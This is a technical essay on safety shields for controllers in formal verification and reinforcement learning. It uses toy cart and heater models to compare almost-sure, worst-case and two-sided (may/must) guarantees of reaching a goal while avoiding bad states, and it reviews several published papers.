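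This fairness concerns the environment, whereas the fairness in Theorem 1 concerns the controller. In an MDP the environment is fair with probability one, because every outcome has a fixed positive probability. But a spurious transition has probability zero in the real system, so the real cart may push infinitely often without ever getting over the ramp. Such a run is unfair in the model. Theorem 1 therefore holds on the model but does not guarantee that the real cart reaches the goal.

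*Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) illustrates the assumption with a robot that tries to remove a block from a table. Each attempt may succeed or fail. A policy that keeps trying will eventually succeed if success has a positive probability, but not if the block is glued to the table.

Rodriguez and colleagues' planner lets users declare which actions have fair outcomes. If they declare none for "push", no policy solves the cart's model, because an adversary can make every push fail and can send the cart into the pit whenever it takes the short track. The planner would then report the gap that the almost-sure computation misses. But it would also find no policy for a ramp that the cart really can climb on one attempt in ten.

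A path can also be misleading when every transition in the model is possible from some real state. Bonet, De Giacomo and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Planning*, consider a counter X that has to reach zero and an action that lowers it by one. Their model records only whether X is zero or positive. In the model, lowering a positive counter leads to either zero or another positive value, so a policy that keeps lowering the counter succeeds if outcomes are fair. They also describe a variant in which the action raises the counter when X = 5. The same model describes this variant, but a run that starts at 5 or above never gets below 5, so it never reaches X = 1, the only value from which the action leads to zero.

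Bonet and colleagues attribute the failure to the model capturing local properties of the system, which concern single transitions, but missing global ones, which concern whole runs. They propose adding a constraint on infinite runs, for example that a counter will reach zero if the controller lowers it infinitely often and raises it only finitely often. A policy that solves the model under this constraint also solves every real problem that satisfies the constraint. Someone still has to show that the real problem satisfies it, and the variant does not.

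### The avoid half of the guarantee

The real cart fails to reach g, but it also never enters x. More generally, if the model is overapproximating, a run of the real system that starts in W′ and takes only actions the reach-avoid shield allows never enters a bad state.

The induction for avoid shields applies without change because a productive region is an inductive invariant. Some paths to the goal may exist only in the model, but the induction doesn't use them. The guarantee also requires no fairness assumption, in line with Remark 1, so it holds even for a controller that always picks "back".

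The cart is no longer guaranteed to be able to reach the goal. Every state of W′ has a path to the goal in the model, but in the real system W′ may contain dead ends, and the shield may lead the controller into them. On a track without "short", for example, the cart would be in a dead end from the start. An engineer who computes a reach-avoid shield on an overapproximating model therefore gets an avoid shield that may be stricter than necessary, and needs separate evidence for the guarantee about the goal.

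That evidence is hard to collect by watching the system. A thousand failed pushes make a high probability of success implausible, but they don't rule out a low one. The probability of a thousand failures in a row would be about 0.00004 if each push succeeded with probability 0.01, but about 0.9 if each succeeded with probability 0.0001.

### Theorems 3 and 4 of Carr and colleagues

Carr and colleagues state in Theorem 3 that every fair and admissible policy under a reach-avoid shield satisfies the specification, and in Theorem 4 that a reach-avoid shield for a graph-preserving model is also a reach-avoid shield for the real system. Together, the two theorems are meant to guarantee that a fair controller reaches the goal even if the engineers know none of the probabilities, as long as the model has exactly the right transitions. Theorem 5 needs only an overapproximating model, but it covers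 only avoid specifications. Their 2025 paper on shields built from submodels again relies on knowing the exact set of transitions.

The algorithm reads only the transitions and not their probabilities, so two models with the same transitions produce the same shield.

The size of a positive probability does not affect whether the controller eventually arrives either. Let p be the probability that a push succeeds, and suppose that the cart chooses between "push" and "back" with a fair coin. From either s or r, the cart reaches g within two steps with probability at least p/2. The probability that it has not arrived after 2k steps is therefore at most

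(1 − p/2)ᵏ,

which tends to zero for every positive p. The probability of eventually reaching g is one for p = 0.5 and also for p = 0.000001, but for p = 0 it drops to zero. An error in a probability is harmless as long as the true value is positive, whereas a spurious transition is exactly the case where the true value is zero.

Aminof and colleagues show that a policy with finite memory reaches a goal with probability one exactly when it reaches the goal on every run in which the outcomes are fair. This equivalence fails for some more complex tasks. In their example, a system moves from the left or right position to the middle, and from the middle to either side. The task is to be on the left and to be there again two steps later. If the moves are random, the system completes the task with probability one. But a run that alternates strictly between left and right is fair, because it takes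 every transition infinitely often, and it never completes the task. According to Aminof and colleagues, several published planning algorithms do not account for this difference.

#### A condition missing from the definitions

Carr and colleagues' Definition 2 leaves a gap in Theorem 3. The definition requires the allowed actions in a winning state to lead only to winning states, but not that the shield allow any particular action. On the real track, the cart can take "short" from s, so s, r and g are all winning states for the reach-avoid specification. The shield computed on the model allows "long" at s and both actions at r. These all lead to winning states, so by Definition 2 it is a reach-avoid shield for the real system too. Theorem 3 would then imply that a fair cart reaches g, but it does not.

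Junges and colleagues' definition of a shield has the same gap, since it lets a shield allow any subset of the actions that stay in the region. Their proof assumes that the controller is allowed to follow the path to the goal. Theorem 3 and their Theorem 1 are correct if the shield allows every action that is certain to stay in the winning region, as ν does here. A smaller set of actions also works if it leaves every state a path to the goal.

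Theorem 4 then has to refer to this kind of shield as well. A graph-preserving model yields the same full set of allowed actions as the real system, so the repaired result holds. The model with two spurious transitions yields a smaller set that omits "short", and the remaining actions give no path to g in the real system.

Carr and colleagues' 2025 definition requires all admissible policies to satisfy the specification. This suits avoid specifications but is too strict for reach-avoid specifications, where the requirement has to be limited to fair policies. Even on an exact model of a climbable ramp, a rule that allows both "push" and "back" would not qualify, because a policy that always picks "back" never reaches the goal.

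### Which controllers are fair

A controller that explores usually meets the fairness condition. Junges and colleagues conclude that most reinforcement learning policies are fair, because they randomize over all actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an ε-greedy controller, which usually takes the action it rates highest but takes a random one with a small probability ε.

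But a positive probability for every action is not always enough. Many training schemes reduce exploration over time. Suppose that the cart pushes with probability 1/(n + 1)² on its n-th visit to the ramp and otherwise goes back. It always has some chance of pushing, but the probability that it never pushes at all is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) ⋯ = 1/2.

Half of all runs therefore miss the goal even if every push succeeds. If the probability falls more slowly, as 1/(n + 1), the cart pushes infinitely often with probability one, and the guarantee holds. Carr and colleagues remark that a policy is fair if it takes every allowed action with positive probability, but this is true only when these probabilities do not shrink too quickly.

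After training, engineers often switch exploration off and have the controller always take its highest-rated action. Such a policy is unfair if it keeps returning to a state in which the shield allows more than one action. It may still reach the goal, for example by always pushing on a climbable ramp, because fairness is sufficient but not necessary. It may also never reach it, for example if the controller is rewarded for distance travelled and has learned that going back and forth earns the most reward. When the transitions are known exactly and the policy has a small finite memory, engineers can check whether it reaches the goal by searching the graph that the policy produces.

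A simpler remedy is to keep a little exploration. At each step, with a fixed probability, the controller takes a random action from those the shield allows. This makes the controller fair, and the shield ensures that the random actions do not lead to a bad state. The only drawback is lower performance.

A shield can also enforce progress. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that it is hard to decide when to intervene, because a controller that has not yet reached its goal might have done so a little later without help. Anand and colleagues avoid choosing a single moment to intervene by using a shield that shifts the controller's action probabilities towards actions that make progress. A parameter sets the strength of the shift, and users can change it while the system runs, for example to send a robot to its charging station when the battery is low. If every state in the winning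 region can reach every other, a small enough parameter value keeps the expected reward as close as desired to the unshielded optimum.

Both remedies replace an assumption about the controller, but they still depend on the transition graph. On the real track, a stronger shift towards progress would only make the cart push more often at a ramp it cannot climb.

### No bound on the number of steps

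Carr and colleagues point out that even with a graph-preserving model and a fair controller, the guarantee sets no limit on how long the controller may take. If a push succeeds with probability p, the coin-tossing cart needs an average of 3/p steps from the ramp and 1 + 3/p from the start. The average from the start is therefore 7 steps for p = 0.5, 301 for p = 0.01 and 3,001 for p = 0.001. For any number of steps, there is a positive probability that the cart has not arrived by then.

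Junges and colleagues saw such delays when they let shielded agents move at random through grid worlds. The agents never entered a bad state and eventually reached their targets, "albeit after many steps". Training can shorten the wait by making useful actions more likely, but the almost-sure guarantee sets no limit on the number of steps. An agent whose battery lasts for 500 steps needs a shield that also enforces a deadline.

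## Reaching the goal in the worst case or by a deadline

An overapproximating model can be used to guarantee that a controller reaches its goal if the guarantee covers every outcome the model allows. Under the worst-case reach-avoid specification, an opponent chooses the outcome of every action, and the controller must reach the goal whatever the opponent chooses. A spurious transition only adds to the opponent's choices, so it cannot make the goal easier to reach. A policy that wins against this opponent therefore also wins in the real system, where only some of those choices can occur.

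### Growing the region backwards from the goal

For the avoid specification, the algorithm started with a large set and shrank it. For worst-case reach-avoid, it starts with the goal states and adds to them:

1. Start with the goal states. Call this set R₀.
2. Add to the current set Rᵢ every state that has an action whose model successors all lie in Rᵢ. Call the result Rᵢ₊₁.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass adds nothing. The final set R is the model's winning region.

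In symbols, each pass computes

Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ { s : ∅ ≠ Post′(s, a) ⊆ Rᵢ for some available action a }.

R contains no bad states, because they are absorbing. The rank of a state is the number of the pass that adds it, and goal states have rank 0. A state of rank i has an action after which every possible next state has rank i − 1 or less, so the controller can reach the goal in at most i steps. From a state outside R, every action has a possible next state outside R, so the opponent can keep the run from ever reaching the goal.

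For example, a second cart approaches a loading dock with a drop beyond it. In the model, "creep" moves the cart forward exactly one cell, "roll" moves it forward two or three, and "wait" leaves it where it is.

| Cells to the dock | Rank | Actions that are certain to lower the rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (already at the goal) |
| 1 | 1 | creep |
| 2 | 2 | creep |
| 3 | 2 | roll |
| 4 | 3 | creep, roll |
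| 5 | 3 | roll |
| 6 | 4 | creep, roll |

If the cart is two cells from the dock, rolling could carry it over the edge, so it has to creep twice. If it is three cells away, rolling takes it to the dock or to the cell just before it, so it needs at most two steps.

Junges and colleagues also use ranks to find policies for the almost-sure specification, but they give a state rank j or lower if its action *may* lead to a state of rank j − 1. The model includes a successful push from the first cart's ramp, so the ramp gets rank 1 under their rule. In the worst-case computation, "push" gives the ramp no rank because the push may also leave the cart there.

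### Forcing progress

As with the almost-sure specification, staying in the winning region R does not guarantee reaching the goal, since the dock cart could wait forever inside R. Against an opponent, even a fair controller may fail, because the opponent can respond to every useful action with an outcome that undoes it.

The simplest remedy is to allow only actions that are certain to lower the rank. For a state s of rank i > 0, this shield allows

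ρ(s) = { a : ∅ ≠ Post′(s, a) ⊆ Rᵢ₋₁ }.

The algorithm added s because it found such an action, so the set is never empty. Every admissible policy then reaches the goal, even if the controller has learned its task badly.

This takes away much of the controller's freedom. The dock cart can never wait, even if waiting would earn it more reward. The shield checks only ranks, so it also forbids creeping when the cart is three or five cells away, although the cart would still reach the dock if creeping were allowed everywhere.

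A more sophisticated shield could allow more behavior, but there is no most permissive shield. For every number n, a shield that lets the cart wait n times in total and then forces progress guarantees arrival. A shield that allowed everything these shields allow would have to let the cart wait any number of times, so the cart might never arrive. Bernet and colleagues' result that parity games may lack a most permissive strategy thus applies even to reaching a goal.

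### Why the guarantee carries over

Suppose that the model is overapproximating, that a run of the real system starts in a state of rank n, and that the controller takes only actions ρ allows. If the run is in a state sₜ of rank i > 0 and the controller takes action aₜ, then

sₜ₊₁ ∈ Post(sₜ, aₜ) ⊆ Post′(sₜ, aₜ) ⊆ Rᵢ₋₁.

The rank falls by at least one in every step, so the run reaches the goal within n steps. It never enters a bad state, because R contains none. The first inclusion is the same as in the proof for avoid specifications. The proof holds even if some of the model's transitions are spurious, because it does not depend on any particular transition occurring.

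The real cart may also reach the goal in fewer steps than its rank. If rolling always moves the cart three cells, the model's two-cell outcome is spurious. A cart that starts six cells away, with rank 4, then arrives in two steps if it rolls whenever it is allowed to.

The proof requires every allowed action to have a successor in the real system. If Post(s, a) is empty, the inclusion still holds, since the empty set is a subset of every set, but the run stops before the goal. Such a run satisfies an avoid specification but violates a reach-avoid one. An action that has no effect still has a successor, the current state, and an overapproximating model must include that transition.

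Under a given policy, every run of the real system is also a run of the model, as long as allowed actions have successors. Any requirement that holds on *every* run of the model therefore holds on every real run. This argument does not cover almost-sure reachability, which can hold even if a set of runs with probability zero never reaches the goal. In the first cart's model, such a set includes the runs in which every push fails, and these are the only runs possible on the real track.

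### Models with different states

So far the model has had the same states as the real system. If the real system has infinitely many states, a finite model has to group them, and engineers need a relation that links each model state to the real states it represents.

A common choice is an alternating simulation relation, which pairs real states with model states. In each pair, for every action in the model state, there is an action in the real state whose every outcome is paired with some outcome of the model action. The relation is called alternating because this condition alternates between "for every" and "there is". To use a controller designed on the model, engineers translate each model action into a matching real action.

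Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, point out two problems with this translation. First, the matching action may depend on the exact real state, but the controller receives only the model state. In one of their examples, two real states share a model state. One action moves the system on from the first and has no effect in the second, and the other action does the reverse. The relation holds because each real state has an action that works, but the controller can't determine which action to take. Second, the translated controller has to contain the whole model, which may have millions of states and billions of transitions.

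Their feedback refinement relation avoids both problems by using the same action on both sides. Every real state must have at least one partner in the model, and two conditions must hold for every real state x and its partner y:

- Every action that has a successor from y in the model also has one from x in the real system.
- If such an action can lead from x to x′, the model contains a transition under the same action from y to every partner of x′.

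If the model has the same states as the real system and each state is its own partner, the first condition becomes the requirement that allowed actions have successors, and the second becomes Post(s, a) ⊆ Post′(s, a). Feedback refinement is therefore the general form of overapproximation that this proof needs. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) notes that it is a special case of alternating simulation.

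Reissig and colleagues prove that a controller that satisfies a specification on the model also satisfies it on the real system. To run on the real system, the controller only has to look up a model state paired with the current real state. The specification can be any requirement on individual runs. Their definition of a system's behaviour includes runs that end because no successor exists, so a system that halts before reaching its goal counts as a failure. When the specification is translated to the model, a model state may count as a goal only if all the real states paired with it are goal states, and it must count as bad if any of them is bad.

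A converse also holds. If the real runs match runs of the model for every controller that can be connected to the model, the pairing must be a feedback refinement relation. Using a weaker condition therefore requires restricting the controllers or using a more complicated translation.

One of their examples shows why sensor errors should not be treated as extra transitions. A sensor may confuse states b and c, and the engineer models this as the system itself jumping between them. In this model, a controller that takes one action in b and another in c reaches the goal. In reality, the sensor may report b every time the system is in c, so the controller keeps taking the action meant for b and the system stays in c forever. The correct approach is to pair each real state with every model state the sensor may report.

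### Deadlines as avoid specifications

If an agent must reach the goal within k steps, engineers can turn the task into an avoid specification. They extend each state s with a counter j of the steps left, which starts at k and falls by one with every action. A state (s, 0) is bad if s is not a goal state, because the time has run out. All original bad states stay bad, and goal states remain absorbing at any counter value.

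The counter works the same way in the model and in the real system, so the extended model overapproximates whenever the original model does. The guarantee for avoid specifications then applies unchanged.

The ranks already solve this extended problem. A state (s, j) is winning exactly when the rank of s is at most j, and the shield allows an action exactly when all its model successors have rank j − 1 or less. A dock cart that starts three cells away with five steps left may therefore wait three times. With two steps left, the shield allows only "roll", because after another wait the model would no longer guarantee arrival in time.

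For a fixed deadline, this is also the most permissive shield possible on the model, as for any avoid specification. It becomes more permissive as k grows, and no value of k gives the most permissive shield of all. Engineers can replace the extended states with a table of ranks and a single counter. For a drone with a battery that lasts 500 steps, this avoids multiplying the number of states by 501.

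Other deadlines take more work to encode. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* mentions the requirement to answer every request within five time units, which engineers can translate into an automaton and combine with the model. Such specifications can take a lot of computation to handle when the time bounds are large. Heim and Dimitrova address this problem in *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* for a safety fragment of temporal logic extended with time-bounded operators.

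In a finite model, a worst-case guarantee of reaching the goal also bounds the number of steps needed, whereas an almost-sure guarantee does not. Every pass of the algorithm except the last adds at least one state, so no rank exceeds the number of non-goal states. If the controller can reach the goal against every opponent, it can therefore do so within that many steps.

### When to intervene without a deadline

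Often there is no obvious deadline, and a very late one would let the controller waste most of its time. One option, described in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is a shield that weighs a penalty for overriding the controller against a penalty for violating the specification. At a traffic light, for example, the first could be a fixed amount per overridden command and the second the length of the longest queue.

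Another option is to hand over control altogether, as in a Simplex architecture, where a switch chooses between an advanced controller and a simpler base controller with proven properties. Engineers originally introduced this architecture to upgrade control systems safely while they run. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues synthesize both the switching logic and extensions of the base controller, aiming to keep the advanced controller active as long as possible while still proving temporal specifications. The earlier conference version covered bounded-liveness properties, which require something to happen by a deadline.

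Switching back to the advanced controller can undo the base controller's progress, so a vehicle may never reach its goal even though both controllers are safe. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) identifies endless oscillation between the two controllers as one way a Simplex architecture can fail to terminate, and gives two designs that rule it out. A rank allows a simple safeguard of this type, in which the switch limits how many times the advanced controller may raise the rank or leave it unchanged.

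The shield of Anand and colleagues gradually raises the probability of actions that make progress when the controller does not take them. The method first computes a strategy template, which lists three kinds of restriction: actions the controller must never take, actions it must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions that make progress. If the controller keeps visiting states where an action from a group is available, it must keep taking actions from that group. The shield counts these visits since the controller last took an action from the group. It adds γ times this count to the probability of each action in the group and rescales all probabilities so that they sum to one. It then sets every probability at or below a threshold θ to zero and rescales again.

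Suppose a controller waits with probability 0.9 and moves on with probability 0.1, and θ is 0.05. After n visits without progress, the rescaled probability of waiting is 0.9/(1 + γn). The shield rules out waiting once n reaches 170 if γ = 0.1, or 17 if γ = 1. Anand and colleagues prove that suitable values of γ and θ make the interference as small as desired over any fixed number of steps, as long as the specification is still achievable, but less interference means a longer wait for progress.

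Anand and colleagues offer two versions of the template, both of which assume that the transition graph is known. One treats the outcomes of actions as an opponent's choices and guarantees that every run satisfies the specification. The other treats them as random and guarantees the specification with probability one. By the argument about runs, the version with an opponent also works on an overapproximating model if the run starts in the model's winning region. The version with random outcomes can fail on such a model in the same way as the first cart's almost-sure shield.

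Anand and colleagues also tried their method without a sound model. In a simulated moon landing, they trained a controller to land safely anywhere, then used the shield to steer it to a randomly placed landing pad. The simulation has eight continuous dimensions, but the shield's model was a two-dimensional grid in which every control action moves the lander by exactly one cell. With the right choice of γ, the lander landed quickly and safely on the pad in 87% of 200 runs. The shield gives useful guidance, but it can't guarantee that the lander will reach the pad or avoid a crash, because the grid leaves out much of what the lander can do.

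### The price on the first cart

For the first cart, the worst-case algorithm stops after one pass. At s, "short" may end in the pit x, and "long" leads to r, which is not yet in the set. At r, "push" may leave the cart at r, and "back" leads to s. The pass adds no states, so the winning region is {g} and the shield allows no action at s. Setting a deadline does not help, however late it is, because s and r have no rank.

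| Spurious transitions in the model | Almost-sure winning region | Worst-case winning region |
|---|---|---|
| none | {s, r, g} | {s, r, g} |
| s to x under "short" | {g} | {g} |
| r to g under "push" | {s, r, g} | {s, r, g} |
| both | {s, r, g} | {g} |

The two computations disagree only when the model contains both spurious transitions. In that case, the almost-sure computation gives a guarantee that is false on the real track, and the worst-case computation gives no guarantee from s. No computation could correctly guarantee arrival from this model alone, because the model also fits a track on which every push fails and the short track always ends in the pit.

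But the goal can be reachable even when the result is empty, since "short" always reaches it on the real track. If the engineers establish this and remove the transition into the pit, s gets rank 1 and the shield sends the cart straight to g. The spurious transition at the ramp can stay in the model, because the guarantee no longer depends on the ramp.

Such losses also occur in realistic control problems. Majumdar, Mallik and Soudjani (2020), in *Symbolic Controller Synthesis for Büchi Specifications on Stochastic Systems*, studied an oscillator and a simple vehicle model that had to visit a target region again and again despite disturbances. An opponent choosing the disturbance could defeat the controller from every initial state with one constant value, but the controller could satisfy the specification with probability one when the disturbance was treated as random.

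Engineers can regain some of these states by assuming that the environment is fair, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. When the environment violates an assumption at runtime, the method of Georgescu and colleagues repairs the specification so that the goals remain achievable, and weakens the goals only if necessary. For the ramp, however, no finite number of failed pushes can disprove the fairness assumption.

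In *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games*, Majumdar, Mallik and colleagues (2021) explain that the opponent in a finite model of a continuous system chooses both the disturbance and the exact real state within the group that a model state represents. They replace the first choice with chance, which makes it easier to find a controller, although the resulting games are harder to solve. The opponent must keep the second choice, because nothing ensures that a system's exact position within a group varies at random from one visit to the next.

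## Bounding the real system from both sides

The worst-case specification gives no guarantee for a cart that climbs its ramp on one attempt in ten, because an opponent could make every push fail. Engineers can recover the almost-sure guarantee for such a cart if they know all the transitions that might happen and a few that definitely can. They can then use these two sets instead of the exact graph.

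### Possible and certain transitions

For each state s and action a, let Post⁺(s, a) contain the possible successors, meaning those that nobody has ruled out. Let Post⁻(s, a) contain the certain successors, meaning those that engineers know to have positive probability. "Certain" refers only to the existence of the transition. An outcome that occurs once in a thousand attempts is certain in this sense if someone has established that it can occur. The real system lies between the two sets:

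Post⁻(s, a) ⊆ Post(s, a) ⊆ Post⁺(s, a).

The possible transitions form an overapproximating model, and the certain transitions form an underapproximating model. Every available action has at least one successor, so if an action has only one possible transition, that transition is also certain.

A productive region had to meet two conditions, and each now uses a different set. Let V be a set of states that contains no bad states, and let ν be a shield. For every state s in V, require that

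- **V is closed under possible transitions:** Post⁺(s, a) ⊆ V for every action a in ν(s).
- **A certain path leads to the goal:** there are states s = s₀, s₁, …, sₖ and actions a₀, …, aₖ₋₁ such that sₖ is a goal state, ν allows each aᵢ in sᵢ, and each sᵢ₊₁ lies in Post⁻(sᵢ, aᵢ).

*Then, in every system between the two sets, every fair and admissible policy that starts in V avoids all bad states and reaches a goal state with probability one.*

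The avoid half is the familiar induction. Every real successor of an allowed action is a possible successor, so the run never leaves V.

The other half follows the earlier argument for fair policies on an exact model. V is finite, so every run visits some state s infinitely often, and a fair policy takes the action a₀ there infinitely often. Because s₁ is a certain successor, each use of a₀ in s leads to s₁ with the same positive probability, whichever system is the real one. The run therefore also visits s₁ infinitely often with probability one. Repeating the argument along the path shows that the run reaches the goal with probability one.

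The conditions don't depend on the exact graph of the real system, so a single shield works for every system between the two sets. With a small change, the algorithm for almost-sure regions finds the largest such V. The changed algorithm uses the possible transitions to check which actions stay in the current set, and the certain ones to search for paths to the goal. The engineers need only one well-chosen certain transition for each non-goal state of V to give every state a path to the goal.

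### Progress without a certain successor

The path condition is slightly too strict. Suppose a cart approaches a railway switch locked in an unknown position, and both branches lead to the goal. The cart will reach the goal either way, but neither branch is a certain successor, so there is no certain path.

Ranks handle this case. Goal states have rank 0. Another state gets a rank if it has an action that cannot lead out of V and for which either at least one certain successor or every possible successor has lower rank. The proof still works because a run that takes an action of the second kind infinitely often moves to a state of lower rank each time, and since there are finitely many such states, it visits at least one of them infinitely often. Majumdar and colleagues use this combined rule in their 2020 paper.

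With the combined rule, the region contains exactly the states from which the goal is almost surely reachable in every system between the two sets. For the states that the algorithm removes, we can construct a system in which no policy succeeds. We choose the successors of each action when the algorithm removes its state. If the action has a possible successor outside the current set, we include that successor together with the certain ones. Otherwise, the action failed both requirements, so we can give it only successors without a rank. In the resulting system, every policy either risks entering a state that the algorithm removed earlier or stays forever among states without a rank. A better controller would not help in these states, so the engineers need to learn more about the transitions.

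The two computations from the earlier sections are the extreme cases. If no transition is known to be certain, only the requirement on all possible successors applies, and the result is the worst-case winning region. If every possible transition is certain, the model is graph-preserving, and the result is the almost-sure winning region. Carr and colleagues' Theorem 4 covers the second case.

After their theorems, Carr and colleagues remark that it is generally impossible to construct a shield with the same hard guarantees if the partial model is relaxed further. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions such as a pair of transition sets, which requires less knowledge than a graph-preserving model but still supports the full reach-avoid guarantee wherever the conditions hold. Where the conditions fail, some system between the two sets makes the guarantee impossible.

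### What the engineers would have to learn about the cart

The table lists what the engineers initially know about the first cart. They have watched it roll back from the ramp but have never tried the short track.

| State | Action | Possible next states | Certain next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| s (start) | short | g or x | none |
| s (start) | long | r | r |
| r (ramp) | push | r or g | r |
| r (ramp) | back | s | s |

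The algorithm blocks "short" because it could end in the pit. The remaining certain transitions only connect s and r to each other, so neither state has a certain path to g, and the algorithm removes both. The resulting region is {g}. The almost-sure computation on the overapproximating model alone wrongly included s and r.

Suppose that on some track the engineers see one push carry the cart over the ramp. The transition from r to g is then certain, so r has a path to the goal, and s has one through "long". However rarely the push succeeds, both states become winning, and the shield allows "long" at s and both actions at r. On the real track the ramp is too steep, so the engineers will never observe this.

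The engineers could instead rule out the fall from the short track, for example by inspecting a guard rail. Then g is the only possible successor of "short", so it is a certain successor. The shield allows the direct route, and r also becomes winning because the cart can go back to s. The doubtful ramp transition can stay merely possible, since no path depends on it.

These two discoveries require different kinds of evidence. A single observation can show that a transition exists, but no number of runs without a fall can prove that a fall is impossible, and rarer transitions usually take more runs to observe. Ruling out a transition therefore usually takes an argument about the system's physics. The single observation must also be sound. If a one-off gust of wind helped the cart over the ramp, or if someone misread the log, the transition does not belong in the certain set.

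The engineers can err on the safe side with each set, because listing too many transitions as possible or too few as certain can only shrink the region. Wrongly listing a transition as certain can make the guarantee of arrival false, but the cart still avoids the pit. Leaving out a possible transition is worse, because the shield may then allow an action that leads to a bad state.

### May and must transitions

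Computer scientists usually call possible transitions "may" transitions and guaranteed ones "must" transitions. Kim Larsen and Bent Thomsen introduced the distinction in 1988 for specifications that leave some of a program's behaviour open. An implementation has to include every must transition and can include any may transition, but no others.

Checking a property on such a model can give three answers: it holds in every implementation, it holds in none, or the check is inconclusive. Luca de Alfaro, Patrice Godefroid and Radha Jagadeesan extended these three-valued abstractions to games in 2004. To prove that a player can win, their method gives that player only the moves it must have and the opponent every move it may have. To prove that the player cannot win, it does the reverse.

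For a shield, the three answers divide the states into those from which the goal is guaranteed, those from which it is unreachable, and those the model leaves undecided. The size of the undecided set shows how much a more precise model could still help. In *An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis*, Mattila, Mo and Murray (2015) build two finite transition systems for a dynamical system, one underapproximating and one overapproximating, and use winning sets to guide iterative refinement of the abstraction.

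### Building both sets for a continuous system

Majumdar and colleagues apply the two-sided approach to systems with continuous states and random disturbances. They divide the state space into finitely many cells, which become the states of the model. A cell is a possible successor if the system enters it with positive probability from *some* point of the current cell. It is a certain successor if the system enters it with probability at least a fixed ε > 0 from *every* point of the current cell.

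The method for computing the sets assumes that the next state is a known function of the current state and action, plus bounded noise. It first encloses all the states that the action would reach from a cell without noise. The possible successors are the cells that noise can reach from at least one of these states. The certain successors are the cells that share more than a boundary with the region that noise can reach from all of them.

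For example, suppose that a robot on a line moves forward by one metre, give or take 0.4 metres, and that each cell is half a metre long. From the cell between 1.0 and 1.5 metres, it can land anywhere between 1.6 and 2.9 metres, so the possible successors are the three cells between 1.5 and 3.0 metres. Only the points between 2.1 and 2.4 metres are reachable from every starting position in that cell, so only the cell from 2.0 to 2.5 metres is certain to be reachable.

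If the cells were a metre long, no successor would be certain, because the noise spans only 0.8 metres and could not bring the two ends of a cell to the same point. Smaller cells improve both sets by removing possible successors and adding certain ones. The computation requires only the range of the noise and where its density is positive, not its exact distribution.

#### Why the probabilities need a lower bound

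The proof relies on each certain transition having a fixed positive probability, as in a finite system. But a cell contains infinitely many points, so the probability of leaving it may be positive at every point yet come arbitrarily close to zero.

Majumdar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system whose state is a number between 0 and 2. From a state s strictly between 0 and 1, the system jumps to the upper half, from 1 to 2, with probability s². Otherwise it moves down to s/(1 + s). A run that starts at 1/2 passes through 1/3, 1/4 and so on until it jumps, and the probability of jumping falls from 1/4 to 1/9 to 1/16. These are the same probabilities as in the example of the cart that pushes less and less often, but here they belong to the system itself. Again, half of the runs never jump, even though the system can jump from every point in the lower half. With the lower bound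 ε in the definition, the upper half is not a certain successor of the lower half, and the false guarantee disappears. If the probability of jumping were 1/2 at every point, the upper half would be a certain successor, and the system would leave the lower half with probability one.

The bound does not have to be known. Majumdar and colleagues show that a positive probability at every point of the cell, including its boundary, is enough if the probabilities vary continuously and a technical condition on the cell boundaries holds. But the same problem can arise in a finite model if the real system changes over time. For example, the cart might never arrive if each failed push polished the ramp and made the next success less likely.

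#### From two sets to a game

In their later paper, Majumdar and colleagues explain why the possible transitions alone are not enough. They compare two systems in which a cell contains two real states and has the same possible successors in both systems. Both real states can move on to the next cell in the first system, but one of them stays in the cell forever in the second. Only the certain transitions distinguish the two systems.

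They build their game from the two sets, and chance replaces the adversary's control over the disturbance. After the controller picks an action, the adversary picks a set containing all the certain successors and at most one other possible successor. Chance then picks the next cell from this set. The adversary needs only one additional successor, because a single bad outcome with positive probability already makes the controller's probability of success less than one. If the controller wins this game with probability one from a cell, the same controller succeeds with probability one from every point of that cell in the real system.

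The adversary can choose differently on each visit, whereas the railway switch stays in one position. This difference does not change the winning region, because the system constructed above defeats every policy using only fixed choices.

#### What the experiments show

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on the oscillator and the vehicle, for which no guarantee had been possible under worst-case disturbances. The vehicle drives at constant speed, so it cannot stop at its target and must return to it repeatedly while avoiding an obstacle. They computed an inner region, from which success with probability one is guaranteed, and an outer region, which contains every state from which such success is possible with a policy that depends only on the current state. The table shows the inner region's share of the outer region's volume.

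| System | Side length of a cell | Worst-case region | Inner region as a share of the outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator | 0.02 | empty | 73.0% |
| Vehicle | 0.1 | empty | 80.0% |
| Vehicle | 0.07 | empty | 83.8% |
| Vehicle | 0.05 | empty | 87.2% |
| Vehicle | 0.04 | empty | 88.9% |

With random noise, the guarantee thus covers most of the states for which one could exist, and the rest are undecided. For the vehicle, shrinking the cells from 0.1 to 0.04 reduced the undecided share from 20% to about 11% but increased the total computing time from 14 minutes to almost five hours. The vehicle has only three state variables, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

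The later paper extends the method to all specifications that a parity automaton can express and tests it on a model of a switch with two stable states. Again, smaller cells narrowed the gap between the inner and outer regions. Majumdar and colleagues compared their tool with an existing one that computes explicit bounds on every transition probability. For one of the two specifications, their tool was at one point more than 150 times faster and used about 150 times less memory at the same level of error. Part of the difference is due to their tool being written in C++ and the other in Python. Unlike the inner and outer regions, the older tool's bounds can also be used to maximize the probability of success where it is below one.

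### Progress groups

The certain set can be empty even when engineers know that the system will make progress. For example, suppose a heater warms a room by between 0.1 and 0.3 degrees per step, and the model's cells are one degree wide. From the cell between 18 and 19 degrees, heating can leave the room in the same cell or take it to the next one. Neither outcome is possible from every temperature in the cell, so the certain set is empty. A room at 18.1 degrees cannot reach 19 in one step, and a room at 18.95 degrees cannot stay below it. An opponent who picks the successors can therefore keep the model in this cell forever, even though the real room leaves it after at most ten steps of heating.

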